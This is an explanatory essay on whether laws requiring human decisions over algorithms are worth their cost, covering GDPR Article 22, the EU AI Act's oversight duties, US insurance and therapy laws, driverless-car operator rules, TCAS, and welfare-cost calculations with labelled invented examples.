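Most studies of accuracy compare people and algorithms over one period, usually while the algorithm is working normally. Suppose an algorithm makes 40 fewer errors than the staff per 1,000 cases in an ordinary year. One year in 20, a data feed breaks or the economy changes suddenly, and it makes 300 more. Its average advantage is then

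0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 300 = 23 errors per 1,000 cases

A study carried out in an ordinary year would report an advantage of 40 for the algorithm. The algorithm is still the better choice here, and would remain so unless bad years came more often than about one in eight or nine. If skilled staff noticed the problem and took over halfway through each bad year, the average advantage would rise to 30.5. Staff who had lost their skill would raise it less. These numbers are invented, but the pandemic car loans and the Allegheny fault were real failures of this kind. Few accuracy studies estimate how often such failures happen.

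People also change their behaviour once they know what affects a score. An applicant can learn which answers raise a hiring test score, and a clinician can learn what to type to avoid an alert. In Allegheny County, staff believed that families who used public services got higher risk scores. If parents came to believe it too, some might avoid drug treatment or mental health care, and the records would become a worse guide to danger. A study using data from before the tool was introduced can't detect such changes. People can game a human decision-maker too, so the comparison depends on which loses more accuracy over time.

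### The conditions that recur

The most common feature of the cases where people helped is that they had information the algorithm lacked. The Colorado teams knew the allegation, the car-parts merchants knew about new products, and the best tenth of bail judges made good use of facts outside the score. But the other judges had the same facts and used them badly, so extra information alone is not enough.

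People are also more likely to improve the result when they can see that the machine has made a mistake. A worker in Allegheny County could open a file and find the earlier reports that the software had counted as zero. In Aberdeen, radiologists could look again at a flagged mammogram and dismiss the alarm. At a hearing, a judge cannot tell a mistaken forecast that a defendant will miss court from a correct one, which may be why overrides there go wrong so often.

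The effect of feedback is harder to assess because few of the studies varied it. The laboratory volunteers who set drug prices seemed to improve when they saw the results of each decision immediately. But child-protection staff did fairly well even though they, like bail judges, see the results of only some of their decisions, so good feedback may not be essential when the other conditions hold.

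Time is the easiest condition for institutions to provide. The mid-Atlantic judges' hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, while the Colorado teams gained most in discussions of 15 minutes or more. But teams also talk longer about difficult cases, so the extra time may not have caused the gain. The Colorado trial did not include a group of people working alone, so it is unclear whether a county would need to pay five people to discuss each report or could get the same result from one person with enough time.

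## What do laws that require a human decision demand, and what do they cost?

The Colorado trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the law prohibited it. Some other laws also require a person to make each decision, while others let the system run and require only a supervisor who can step in. Baum and Laux call the first role a gate and the second a switch.

In the invented court, a law that requires a gate adds at least 35 errors per 1,000 cases, because it forbids letting the algorithm decide by default. A law that requires a switch lets the algorithm decide by default and adds no errors, as long as the supervisor's exceptions are few and mostly sound.

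### Decisions that software may not make alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A loan refusal is a typical example.

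The exceptions are when automation is necessary for a contract with the person, when the person explicitly consents to it, and when national or EU law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A bank whose customers have consented can therefore let software refuse loans and assign staff only to the refusals that customers dispute.

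The word "solely" limits what the article covers. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think most AI systems probably fall outside it because a person plays some part. Baum and Laux point out that a clerk who approves every output without checking anything seems to satisfy the wording. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2017 guidance, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

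In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rules on automated decisions may then apply even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

Britain's version now depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, according to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Britain has also limited its general ban on automated decisions to those that use sensitive data, such as health records, and allows others with safeguards.

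The EU may loosen its rule too. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that a European Commission proposal would turn the ban into a permission with conditions. In April 2026 the member states discussed a compromise that keeps the ban but relaxes the contract exception, so that a lender could call automation necessary even if its staff could make the same decision (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The member states agreed a position on the wider package on 21 October, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations must wait for the European Parliament to agree its own.

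### Systems that a person must be able to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment, education and policing. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseer must be able to do, including interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and halt the system.

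None of this requires her to approve each decision, so Baum and Laux classify the overseer as a switch. They argue that a well-prepared switch can protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to demand. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

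Article 14 warns only against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's advice. Clinicians advised by a stronger AI mostly made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and training supervisors only to resist the machine could make this worse. The warning makes more sense for a weak system, such as the bowel-lesion software whose wrong advice often misled doctors.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow setup of national authorities. It adds that systems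 on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using a hiring tool for years without meeting Article 14.

### Denials of care, therapy and dismissals

American states have mostly written rules for particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional deny, delay or reduce care as not medically necessary, though insurers may use software in the process. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related laws. Nebraska's prohibits denials based solely on an algorithm, while Texas's bars automated systems from making them even in part.

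These laws require a human decision only for denials, so software may still approve care. If it approves the clear cases and sends the rest to a doctor, she can prevent wrongful denials but not the software's wrongful approvals. The insurer then pays for some unnecessary treatment, which its customers fund through their premiums. The rule makes sense if a wrongful denial does much more harm than a wrongful approval, as it often will for a seriously ill patient.

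A required signature does not guarantee a review, however. ProPublica's 2023 article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna disputed the account. Arizona's law is meant to prevent this by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

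An Illinois law from August 2025 goes further than the insurance rules. It bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or communicating with clients as a therapist would, and it requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

How much this rule harms people depends on what they get instead. In a 2025 randomised trial of 210 adults by Heinz and colleagues, symptoms of depression fell much more among people who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. This suggests that a ban could harm people who would otherwise get no treatment, but the trial offers little evidence about people who would see a therapist, because it did not compare the chatbot with one. Therabot was also built for therapy and staff monitored its messages, while the Illinois law covers general chatbots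 offered as therapy without being tested in a trial like this.

In September 2026 California banned firing workers by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on automated management in 2025, calling its restrictions too broad. Like "solely" in Article 22, "alone" is hard to apply, because a manager who approves a list of names in a few seconds has technically taken part. The ban's effect will depend on what courts and regulators accept as a human decision.

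### Can people do what the laws expect?

Green's 2022 journal article divides oversight policies into three groups. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that a person be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human oversight be "meaningful". He argues that all of them rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence on overrides mostly supports him. Bail judges and recruiters were free to overrule the software, and on average they made worse decisions as a result.

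Green also thinks the policies do harm by making a bad algorithm look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed tool, point to the employee who signs off on its output, and blame her when something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing". They also describe how an EU proposal on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have given companies a legal incentive to claim that a person played a role in their systems, because it left out systems where one did.

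Defenders of oversight accept much of this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones, and that a poorly designed role can leave a person responsible for harm she has no power to prevent. They reply that the remedy is better design, and they distinguish three levels of success:

- In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do.
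- In error detection, she spots wrong outputs and decides whether to override them.
- In synergy, the pair achieves complementarity.

This weakens Green's case somewhat, because most of the experiments test for synergy. A supervisor who fails that test may still be worth having if she can take over in an emergency. Child-protection staff in Allegheny County caught many of the scores that a software fault had made too low, and human underwriters adapted to the pandemic faster than automated lenders did. But people can only take over successfully if they notice the failure and still have the skill to do the work, and a legal requirement doesn't create that attention or skill.

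Gaube and colleagues also want organisations to spread oversight over several people. A radiologist might correct a single report, while a developer looks for declining accuracy across thousands and a compliance officer can order retraining. This seems more promising than relying on one reviewer, since nobody can see a slow decline in a single case. Baum and Laux recommend sharing oversight particularly where the same person both makes the decisions and supervises the system, because she would otherwise be checking a process she is part of.

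A court or regulator still has to decide whether a given supervisor is effective. Baum and Laux say that a threshold is hard to specify without an agreed measure of "safe enough". Until someone sets a threshold, a company can meet the rule with training records and a stop button, whether or not its supervisors catch errors. None of this affects the separate defence that a human decision has value in itself.

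### A human driver in a driverless car

Lives depend on human-operator rules for vehicles, which require a person in the vehicle who can take control, even if the software does all the driving.

The main evidence on how driverless cars compare with human drivers comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In a 2025 paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared the crash rates of Waymo cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death. They also had 96 percent fewer intersection crashes with any injury and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

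Waymo's own staff did the study, and the human crash rates had to be adjusted because people do not report every crash to the police. The cars drove in a few mostly warm cities, so the results may not carry over to snow or rural roads. There were also few serious crashes, so the 85 percent figure has a wide margin of error. Insurance claims offer a partial check, since they reflect who was liable for a crash. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injury over 25.3 million miles.

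Nobody can yet say much about deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of seeing no deaths in *n* miles would be

*e*^(−*rn*), where *r* is the death rate per mile

This falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, which means 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's 56.7 million miles are about a fifth of that distance, and any deaths would increase the distance required.

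The Waymo studies compare driverless cars with ordinary human drivers. They don't test whether the same car is safer with a person ready to take over, which a legislator considering a human-operator rule also needs to know. A person in that role can fail to act. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator for emergency braking, and the operator had been looking at her phone.

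In 2023 another driver's car knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A person in the driver's seat would very likely have known not to move the car. The event was rare, but anyone present would have understood it, whereas the Tempe operator had to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened. How much an operator helps therefore depends on whether she has time to react and is still paying attention.

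### The price of waiting

Keeping driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect could lead to more road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND report, Kalra and Groves modelled American road deaths over several decades under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast people adopt driverless cars and how fast the cars improve. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

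In the model, waiting to introduce self-driving vehicles never saved a meaningful number of lives over the long term, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early vehicles save only a few lives each year, but they save them sooner, and driving on real roads may help the software improve. The model does not predict which scenario will happen. A few terrible early crashes could also turn the public against the technology and delay it by years, in which case starting early might lead to more deaths.

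Kalra and Groves modelled safety thresholds, which is different from requiring an operator. If an operator rule ended driverless services altogether, the annual loss would be roughly the number of road deaths, times the share of driving that these cars would have done, times the reduction in the death rate. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving with half the usual death rate, the rule would cost

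40,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2,000 lives a year

The share and the reduction are invented. If companies instead kept the service running and paid for operators, fewer lives would be lost. The number would depend on how much growth slowed and on how many crashes the operators caused or prevented.

Lawmakers have disagreed about such rules. California's legislature passed bills requiring a human operator in heavy automated trucks in 2023 and 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed both. The Teamsters union supported the bills partly to protect drivers' jobs, an aim that crash rates cannot measure. Kentucky's 2024 law allowed driverless vehicles but required a human driver in the heaviest trucks until the end of July 2026. When New York City let Waymo test a few cars in 2025, state law still required a person behind the wheel.

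### When pilots must follow the machine

Aviation rules give a collision-avoidance system called TCAS priority over air traffic controllers. Airliners carry TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If two planes come too close, their systems coordinate and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots must follow these instructions even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

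The rule was less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens, and the main telephone system was out of service. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, the Russian crew got a TCAS instruction to climb and the cargo crew got one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

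German investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, tightened them in 2003. Japan had already asked the agency for changes after a near miss in 2001, when the crew of one airliner also followed a controller instead of TCAS.

An override is unusually dangerous here because the two planes' instructions are paired. If one crew departs from its instruction, the other plane's instruction may become the wrong one, as it did over Überlingen. The controller also had older information than the aircraft and only seconds to act. A bail hearing doesn't have these features, so the aviation rule gives little support to automating court decisions. The rule does show that regulators will put a machine above a person when the system is well tested and the task is narrow. On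 most aircraft the pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they have very little discretion over it.

### Laws without evaluations

Regulators changed the TCAS rule after investigators reconstructed a failure in detail. Laws that require a human decision rarely get such scrutiny. Green found that the policies he reviewed lacked evidence that the required oversight worked, and few studies since have measured how such a law affects the decisions it covers.

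Some of the reasons are practical. Article 22 took effect across the EU at once, so researchers can't compare member states that have it with similar ones that don't. The high-risk duties in Article 14 do not apply yet. Most of the American state laws are only a year or two old, and many organisations already had people making the decisions that the laws require people to make.

The insurance laws are the best ones to test, because states adopted them at different times and many states have none. Researchers could compare insurers before and after each law, much as Hoffman and colleagues compared workplaces before and after they adopted the hiring test. If patients overturned a smaller share of denials on appeal after a law took effect, that would suggest that doctors' reviews prevent errors. But most patients never appeal, so researchers would also need to review a random sample of denials,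 and a sample of approvals to see how much unnecessary care insurers cover under the law.

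## How is an accuracy gap turned into a welfare cost?

A study of the insurance laws could count the wrongful denials that doctors prevented, the wrongful approvals that got through and the hours the doctors spent. To decide whether a law was worth having, someone would have to put all three in one unit, usually money. For a rule that leaves a yes-or-no decision to a person, the conversion is

cost = cases × [base rate × extra misses × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × extra false alarms × cost of a false alarm] + cost of human time

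- Cases are the decisions the rule covers, for instance in a year.
- The base rate is the share of cases in which the condition is present, such as patients who are ill or defendants who would offend.
- Extra misses are the person's miss rate minus the algorithm's, among cases where the condition is present.
- Extra false alarms are the person's false alarm rate minus the algorithm's, among all the other cases.
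- The cost of a miss is the harm that a correct decision would have prevented, minus what it would have cost to prevent it.
- The cost of a false alarm is the harm of acting needlessly, such as an unnecessary biopsy or a night in jail.
- Human time is what the institution pays people for work the algorithm would otherwise do, minus the cost of running and monitoring the algorithm.

"The person" means whoever decides under the rule, with the algorithm's advice if the rule allows it. "The algorithm" means the best arrangement the rule forbids. Either gap can be negative, which means the person does better on that kind of error.

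### A screening programme

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent are ill. A person reading the images catches 80 percent of the ill and wrongly recalls 10 percent of the healthy. An algorithm catches 85 percent and wrongly recalls 9 percent. A miss costs $50,000, a false alarm $500 and a reading $10.

| | Person | Algorithm | Extra under the rule | Cost |
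|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people missed | 20 | 15 | 5 | $250,000 |
| Healthy people recalled | 990 | 891 | 99 | $49,500 |
| Readings by a person | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | $100,000 |

A rule that requires a person to read every image costs $399,500, or about $40 a case. The five extra misses account for most of that, and their number depends on how common the illness is. If 5 percent of the people were ill, the same accuracy gap would mean 25 extra misses, costing $1.25 million. If one in 1,000 were ill, the misses would cost $25,000, and the readers' pay would be the largest cost.

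The cost of the misses is also the least certain item. If researchers had measured each sensitivity on a separate group of 100 ill people, the plausible range for the 5-point gap would run from about 5 points in the person's favour to 15 in the algorithm's. The $250,000 cost could then be anything from a saving of about $250,000 to a cost of about $750,000.

If the algorithm recalls 12 percent of healthy people instead of 9, it still misses five fewer ill people than the person does, but it raises 198 more false alarms (1,188 against her 990). Leaving reading time aside, the person does better only if a miss costs less than about 40 false alarms (198 divided by 5). At the prices above, a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, so the algorithm is still better by $151,000.

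Including the cost of reading time changes this comparison too. The person's 198 fewer false alarms save $99,000, but her readings cost $100,000, so at these prices the algorithm is cheaper overall, however little a miss costs.

### Where the prices come from

Health economists often measure harm in quality-adjusted life-years, where a year in full health counts as 1 and a year with a disability counts as less. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) uses this unit to value tests for heart attack, defined there as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart.

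In an appendix, Mullainathan and Obermeyer list the figures behind their prices. They assume that a fifth of heart attacks are fatal and that the survivors lose an eighth of the value of each remaining year. A patient who would otherwise live 20 more years then loses an average of

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 20 = 6 life-years

Prompt treatment prevents only about a quarter of this six-year loss, or 1.5 life-years. At $150,000 per life-year, a common threshold in American health economics, that is worth $225,000. A stent (a tube that holds the artery open) costs $15,000, and the procedure that finds the blockage costs $28,000. Subtracting both leaves about $182,000 as the cost of missing this patient's blockage. Counting all six life-years would put the cost at nearly $900,000 and greatly exaggerate the benefit of better testing.

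Safety regulators usually convert deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from how much money people accept for taking small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, together they receive $10 million for one expected death. American agencies have used somewhat higher values. At $10 million a life, the hypothetical rule for driverless cars that led to 2,000 more deaths a year would cost $20 billion a year.

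Crime and detention are harder to price. For crime, researchers add up victims' medical bills and lost earnings, use court awards for pain and suffering, or ask households what they would pay for less crime. For detention, they can count the jail's daily cost and the defendant's lost wages, but few people would say lost wages cover the full harm of being locked up.

The strict rule's errors in the invented court can also be put in dollars, using invented prices of $30,000 for each missed offender and $10,000 for each needless jailing. The rule added 35 errors per 1,000 hearings. If 15 of these were missed offenders and 20 were needless jailings, the rule would cost $650,000, or $650 a hearing. If it instead led to 50 more needless jailings and 15 fewer missed offenders, errors would still rise by 35, but the rule would cost $50,000.

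Some researchers infer how much an error matters from the experts' own choices, as Agarwal and colleagues did to estimate how much radiologists minded a false alarm. For heart attacks, Mullainathan and Obermeyer also cite tolerances that the profession has stated directly. In surveys, emergency doctors accepted missing up to 1 percent of heart attacks, and under clinical rules, doctors should test any group of patients with more than a 2 percent chance of a serious heart event in the next 30 days. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's own threshold of $150,000 per life-year implies a testing cutoff of 3.2 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from 2 percent.

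An expert's decisions show how much she values each outcome only if she forecasts well. A judge who jails almost everyone may think crime is terrible, or she may overestimate how many defendants would commit crimes if released. Someone who infers her values from her decisions will conclude in both cases that she thinks crime is terrible.

### Comparing without a price

Decision-curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, lets researchers compare decision-makers without settling on one price. It starts from the threshold probability *t*, the lowest risk at which someone would want to act. A woman who wants further tests if her chance of cancer is at least 1 in 20 is willing to accept 19 needless tests for each one that finds a cancer. In general, a threshold of *t* means that a miss is as bad as (1 − *t*) / *t* false alarms. Among *n* people,

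net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a net benefit of 55 per 10,000 is as good as finding 55 ill people with no false alarms. The table applies this measure to the screening programme, using the algorithm that recalls 12 percent of healthy people.

| A miss is as bad as | Threshold | Person | Algorithm | Recall everyone |
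|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | 4.8% | 30.5 | 25.6 | −395 |
| 40 false alarms | 2.4% | 55.3 | 55.3 | −148 |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 70.1 | 73.1 | 1 |

The person does better in the top row and the algorithm does better in the bottom row, and they cross at about 40, as before. The gap of 3 in the bottom row, at $50,000 for each ill person found, is the earlier difference of $151,000. The last column shows that both do far better than recalling everyone. Recalling nobody always scores zero.

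If one decision-maker has the higher net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might hold, people don't need to agree on a threshold to choose between them. The table is a little unfair to the algorithm because it holds the cutoff fixed. An algorithm that gives a probability can flag everyone above the user's chosen threshold, and a full decision curve moves the cutoff with that threshold. With a higher cutoff, the algorithm might catch up in the top row.

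The heart attack costs also imply a risk threshold for testing. A needless procedure costs $28,000 and a missed heart attack costs $182,000, or 6.5 times as much, so testing is worthwhile when the risk is above about 13 percent. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found a break-even point of 12 percent for the mix of patients and tests in their data.

### Tests for heart attack

Doctors in an emergency department can check for a blockage in the heart's arteries with a stress test or catheterization. A stress test monitors the heart under exertion and costs about $4,000. In catheterization, which costs $28,000, a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied 246,265 visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9 percent of those visits, and 14.6 percent of the tested patients went on to treatment.

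The researchers trained a model on some of the patients to predict which tests would find a blockage, using only what the hospital knew when a patient arrived. They then sorted the other patients by predicted risk and looked at what had happened to them. Overall, testing cost $89,714 per life-year gained, which looked like good value, but the figure was $46,017 for the riskiest fifth of the tested patients and $1,352,466 for the least risky fifth.

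If a life-year is valued at $150,000, 62 percent of the tests were not worth doing. Together, those tests cost $265,114 per life-year gained, so each dollar spent on them bought about 57 cents' worth of health.

Doctors also failed to test many high-risk patients. Nobody knows what those tests would have shown (the selective labels problem), so Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted the untested patients' later heart attacks, cardiac arrests and deaths. In the small group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6 percent had one of these events within 30 days. About 7 percent of all untested patients were in groups whose event rate clearly exceeded the 2 percent limit.

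The doctors might have recognised the danger and judged these patients too frail for treatment. To check, the researchers looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an electrocardiogram, a cheap tracing of the heart that doctors order on slight suspicion. Of these, 4.3 percent had a serious heart event.

The strongest evidence comes from chance differences in who was on duty, since staff on some shifts tested more patients than staff on others. On average, extra testing made no significant difference to health. But among patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived during the shifts with the most testing were about a third (2.5 percentage points) less likely to die within a year.

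In a simulation that Mullainathan and Obermeyer call very conservative, better allocation cut the number of tests by 47 percent and lowered the cost to $59,390 per life-year. About 29 percent of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors had not tested. The number of patients who needed a test and did not get one is much less settled, with estimates ranging from 16 percent to nearly 100 percent of the number now tested.

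These estimates don't measure the cost of letting doctors overrule an algorithm, because the doctors never saw its forecasts. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest giving doctors the forecasts to combine with what they know about the patient. If doctors used the forecasts well, leaving the decision to them might cost little.

### Different values, or a mistake?

Hospitals earn money from tests, and doctors may fear being sued for a missed heart attack. Either motive would lead a doctor to test too many people, but if she judged risk accurately, she would still test the riskiest first, however much she wanted to avoid missing a heart attack. The doctors tested some low-risk patients while skipping some high-risk ones, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that they were also misjudging the risk.

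Doctors also appear to test too few high-risk patients. On the shifts that tested least, patients in the highest-risk group had a 5.8 percent chance of a test, against 32.3 percent on the shifts that tested most. If doctors had only been too eager to test, the shifts that tested least would mostly have skipped low-risk patients. Pushing doctors to test less might therefore save money but lead to more deaths.

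*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a general statistical test for such mistakes, for use in settings such as hiring, medical diagnosis and bail. Suppose a judge releases some defendants from one group, and 30 percent of them miss court. She jails some from another group, and the results of more lenient judges show that at most 15 percent of those would have missed court. If the differences between the groups matter to her only because they affect risk, she can't justify both choices, however much weight she puts on avoiding needless jailing. She could reduce missed court dates without jailing more people by jailing some of those she releases and releasing an equal number of those she jails.

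The conclusion depends on which facts the researcher assumes in advance that a judge may care about for their own sake. A researcher who assumed that age could matter to a judge only as a sign of risk would call the Virginia judges' leniency towards young defendants a forecasting mistake, although it may have been mercy.

### Preventing strokes

Medical authorities often urge doctors to follow guidelines more closely. In *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement* (VoxEU), the economist Charles Manski argues that no welfare analysis supports the belief that this is better for society than leaving doctors to decide. Research on atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, shows how hard such an analysis can be.

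Atrial fibrillation makes a stroke about five times as likely. The blood thinner warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. In 2006, American guidelines began to base treatment on the CHADS2 score, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. The score does not measure the risk of bleeding.

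Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, followed nearly 5,800 doctors and 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US veterans' health system. Doctors who had mentioned the score in their notes still departed from the guidelines in more than 40 percent of cases. The researchers used data from eight randomised trials to estimate how much warfarin would lower each patient's risk of stroke. On these estimates, the doctors chose which patients to treat about as well as random selection would have.

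If doctors had treated the same number of patients but chosen those with the highest scores, they would have prevented 14 percent more strokes for each bleed they caused. A better guideline built from the trial data would have raised the gain to 22 percent. The trials did not show conclusively which patients the drug was most likely to make bleed, so these gains come from differences in the strokes prevented.

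In 2025 the team presented a revised version that changed the conclusion. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025), in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, write the value of treating a patient as

value = strokes prevented − β × bleeds caused

where β is the harm of a bleed relative to a stroke. It does the same job as *w*, the weight on a false alarm. They found that the veterans who stood to gain most from warfarin also tended to be at higher risk of bleeding. The veterans' average risk was 5.0 percent, against 2.7 percent for patients in the trials, so the trials were a poor guide to the danger.

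Suppose warfarin lowers one patient's chance of a stroke by 3 percentage points and another's by 6, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke. If the drug raises both patients' chance of a bleed by 3 points, the second patient gains 3 points overall and the first gains nothing. If it instead raises the chance by 1 point for the first patient and by 5 for the second, who was already prone to bleeding, the first gains 2 points and the second only 1. Ranking patients by stroke risk would then put the second patient first, even though the first benefits more from the drug.

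Abaluck and colleagues cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, so they worked out both. If the extra bleeding is unrelated to the benefit, none of the doctors did better than strictly following the score. If the extra bleeding is proportional to each patient's existing risk, more than 90 percent did better, and following the score could be worse than choosing patients at random. The doctors seem to have considered the risk of bleeding, which the score leaves out.

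Both versions used the same patients and prescriptions, but the estimated cost of leaving the decision to doctors went from substantial to possibly negative because the researchers stopped assuming they knew how the side effect varied. The bail researchers run a milder version of this risk whenever they leave a harm out of the outcome they measure.

### How the sum goes wrong

Summary scores are a common source of error. In the second version of the screening example, the person is right about 89.9 percent of people and the algorithm about 88.0 percent, but the algorithm's decisions cost $151,000 less because a few misses cost more than many false alarms. An AUC can also mislead because it averages over cutoffs that no hospital would use. Similarly, we cannot convert the finding that formulas are about 10 percent more accurate than experts into money without knowing which errors the formulas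 avoided.

Simulations can also predict gains that never happen. Taken at face value, the heart attack model predicted 2,738 blockages among the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested, about ten times as many as doctors' tests had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible, and when they added electrocardiograms, which the doctors had seen, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. The bail simulation predicted a cut in crime of up to a quarter, but no court has adopted the policy it simulated.

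Adding up the costs also hides who bears them. In the screening programme, five people lose the chance of early treatment, 99 healthy people go through needless tests and the programme pays the readers. The total treats a dollar as equally important to all of them. Prices based on earnings make this worse, because a week in jail then seems to do less harm to a cleaner than to a lawyer. Warfarin is an easier case because the same patient faces the risks of stroke and bleeding, and a doctor can ask her how she weighs the two. The formula also leaves out whatever people would pay to make the decision themselves, which researchers have to measure separately.

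Finally, an estimate can go out of date when a new model arrives. If the screening algorithm's sensitivity rises from 85 to 90 percent, with false alarms still at 9 percent, the rule causes 10 extra misses instead of five. Its cost rises from $399,500 to $649,500, or about $65 a case, although the human readers are as accurate as before. If they also see the new model's advice and use it well, the gap may shrink again. An algorithm can also lose accuracy at a hospital with different patients or scanners, so a cost estimated for one version at one site may be too high or too low for another.

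## Does evidence from prediction carry over to decisions about values?

Heart attacks and loan defaults are recorded in ways everyone accepts, so researchers can check people's and algorithms' forecasts against the same facts. No record shows how many years in prison a burglary deserves, or how much danger justifies taking a child from her parents. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk assessment partly because a missed court date gives a fairly clear benchmark, while the correctness of a legal opinion or the right size of a damages award is hard to measure.

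Decisions of this second kind are value-laden because they depend on which aims matter and how much, as well as on what will happen. Some people think the evidence about prediction still applies to these decisions, because people apply their own values as erratically as they weigh evidence. Others think it cannot apply, because the decision consists of choosing how much weight to give each aim. Those in between accept the evidence for the factual part of a decision and leave the weights to people.

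### The target and what it leaves out

Under bail law, a judge's task is almost entirely prediction. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) notes that at sentencing a judge also considers the defendant's remorse and society's sense of what he deserves. The law seldom specifies how much each should count. *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution* notes that American sentencing statutes rarely express a clear preference for retribution over the other aims.

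A tool that predicts only reoffending omits other aims of sentencing, such as retribution and mercy. Suppose a court can send 100 offenders to treatment instead of prison. The tool picks the 100 with the lowest risk, and 15 of them reoffend. The judge gives 30 of the places to teenagers whom the tool would have passed over, and 25 of her 100 reoffend. Her choice led to 10 more people reoffending, but if she thinks keeping three teenagers out of prison is worth more than preventing one person from reoffending, it was still the better choice by her own values. She can learn from the data how much reoffending her leniency adds, but she still has to decide whether to accept it. Virginia's judges seem to have accepted more reoffending when they were lenient with young defendants.

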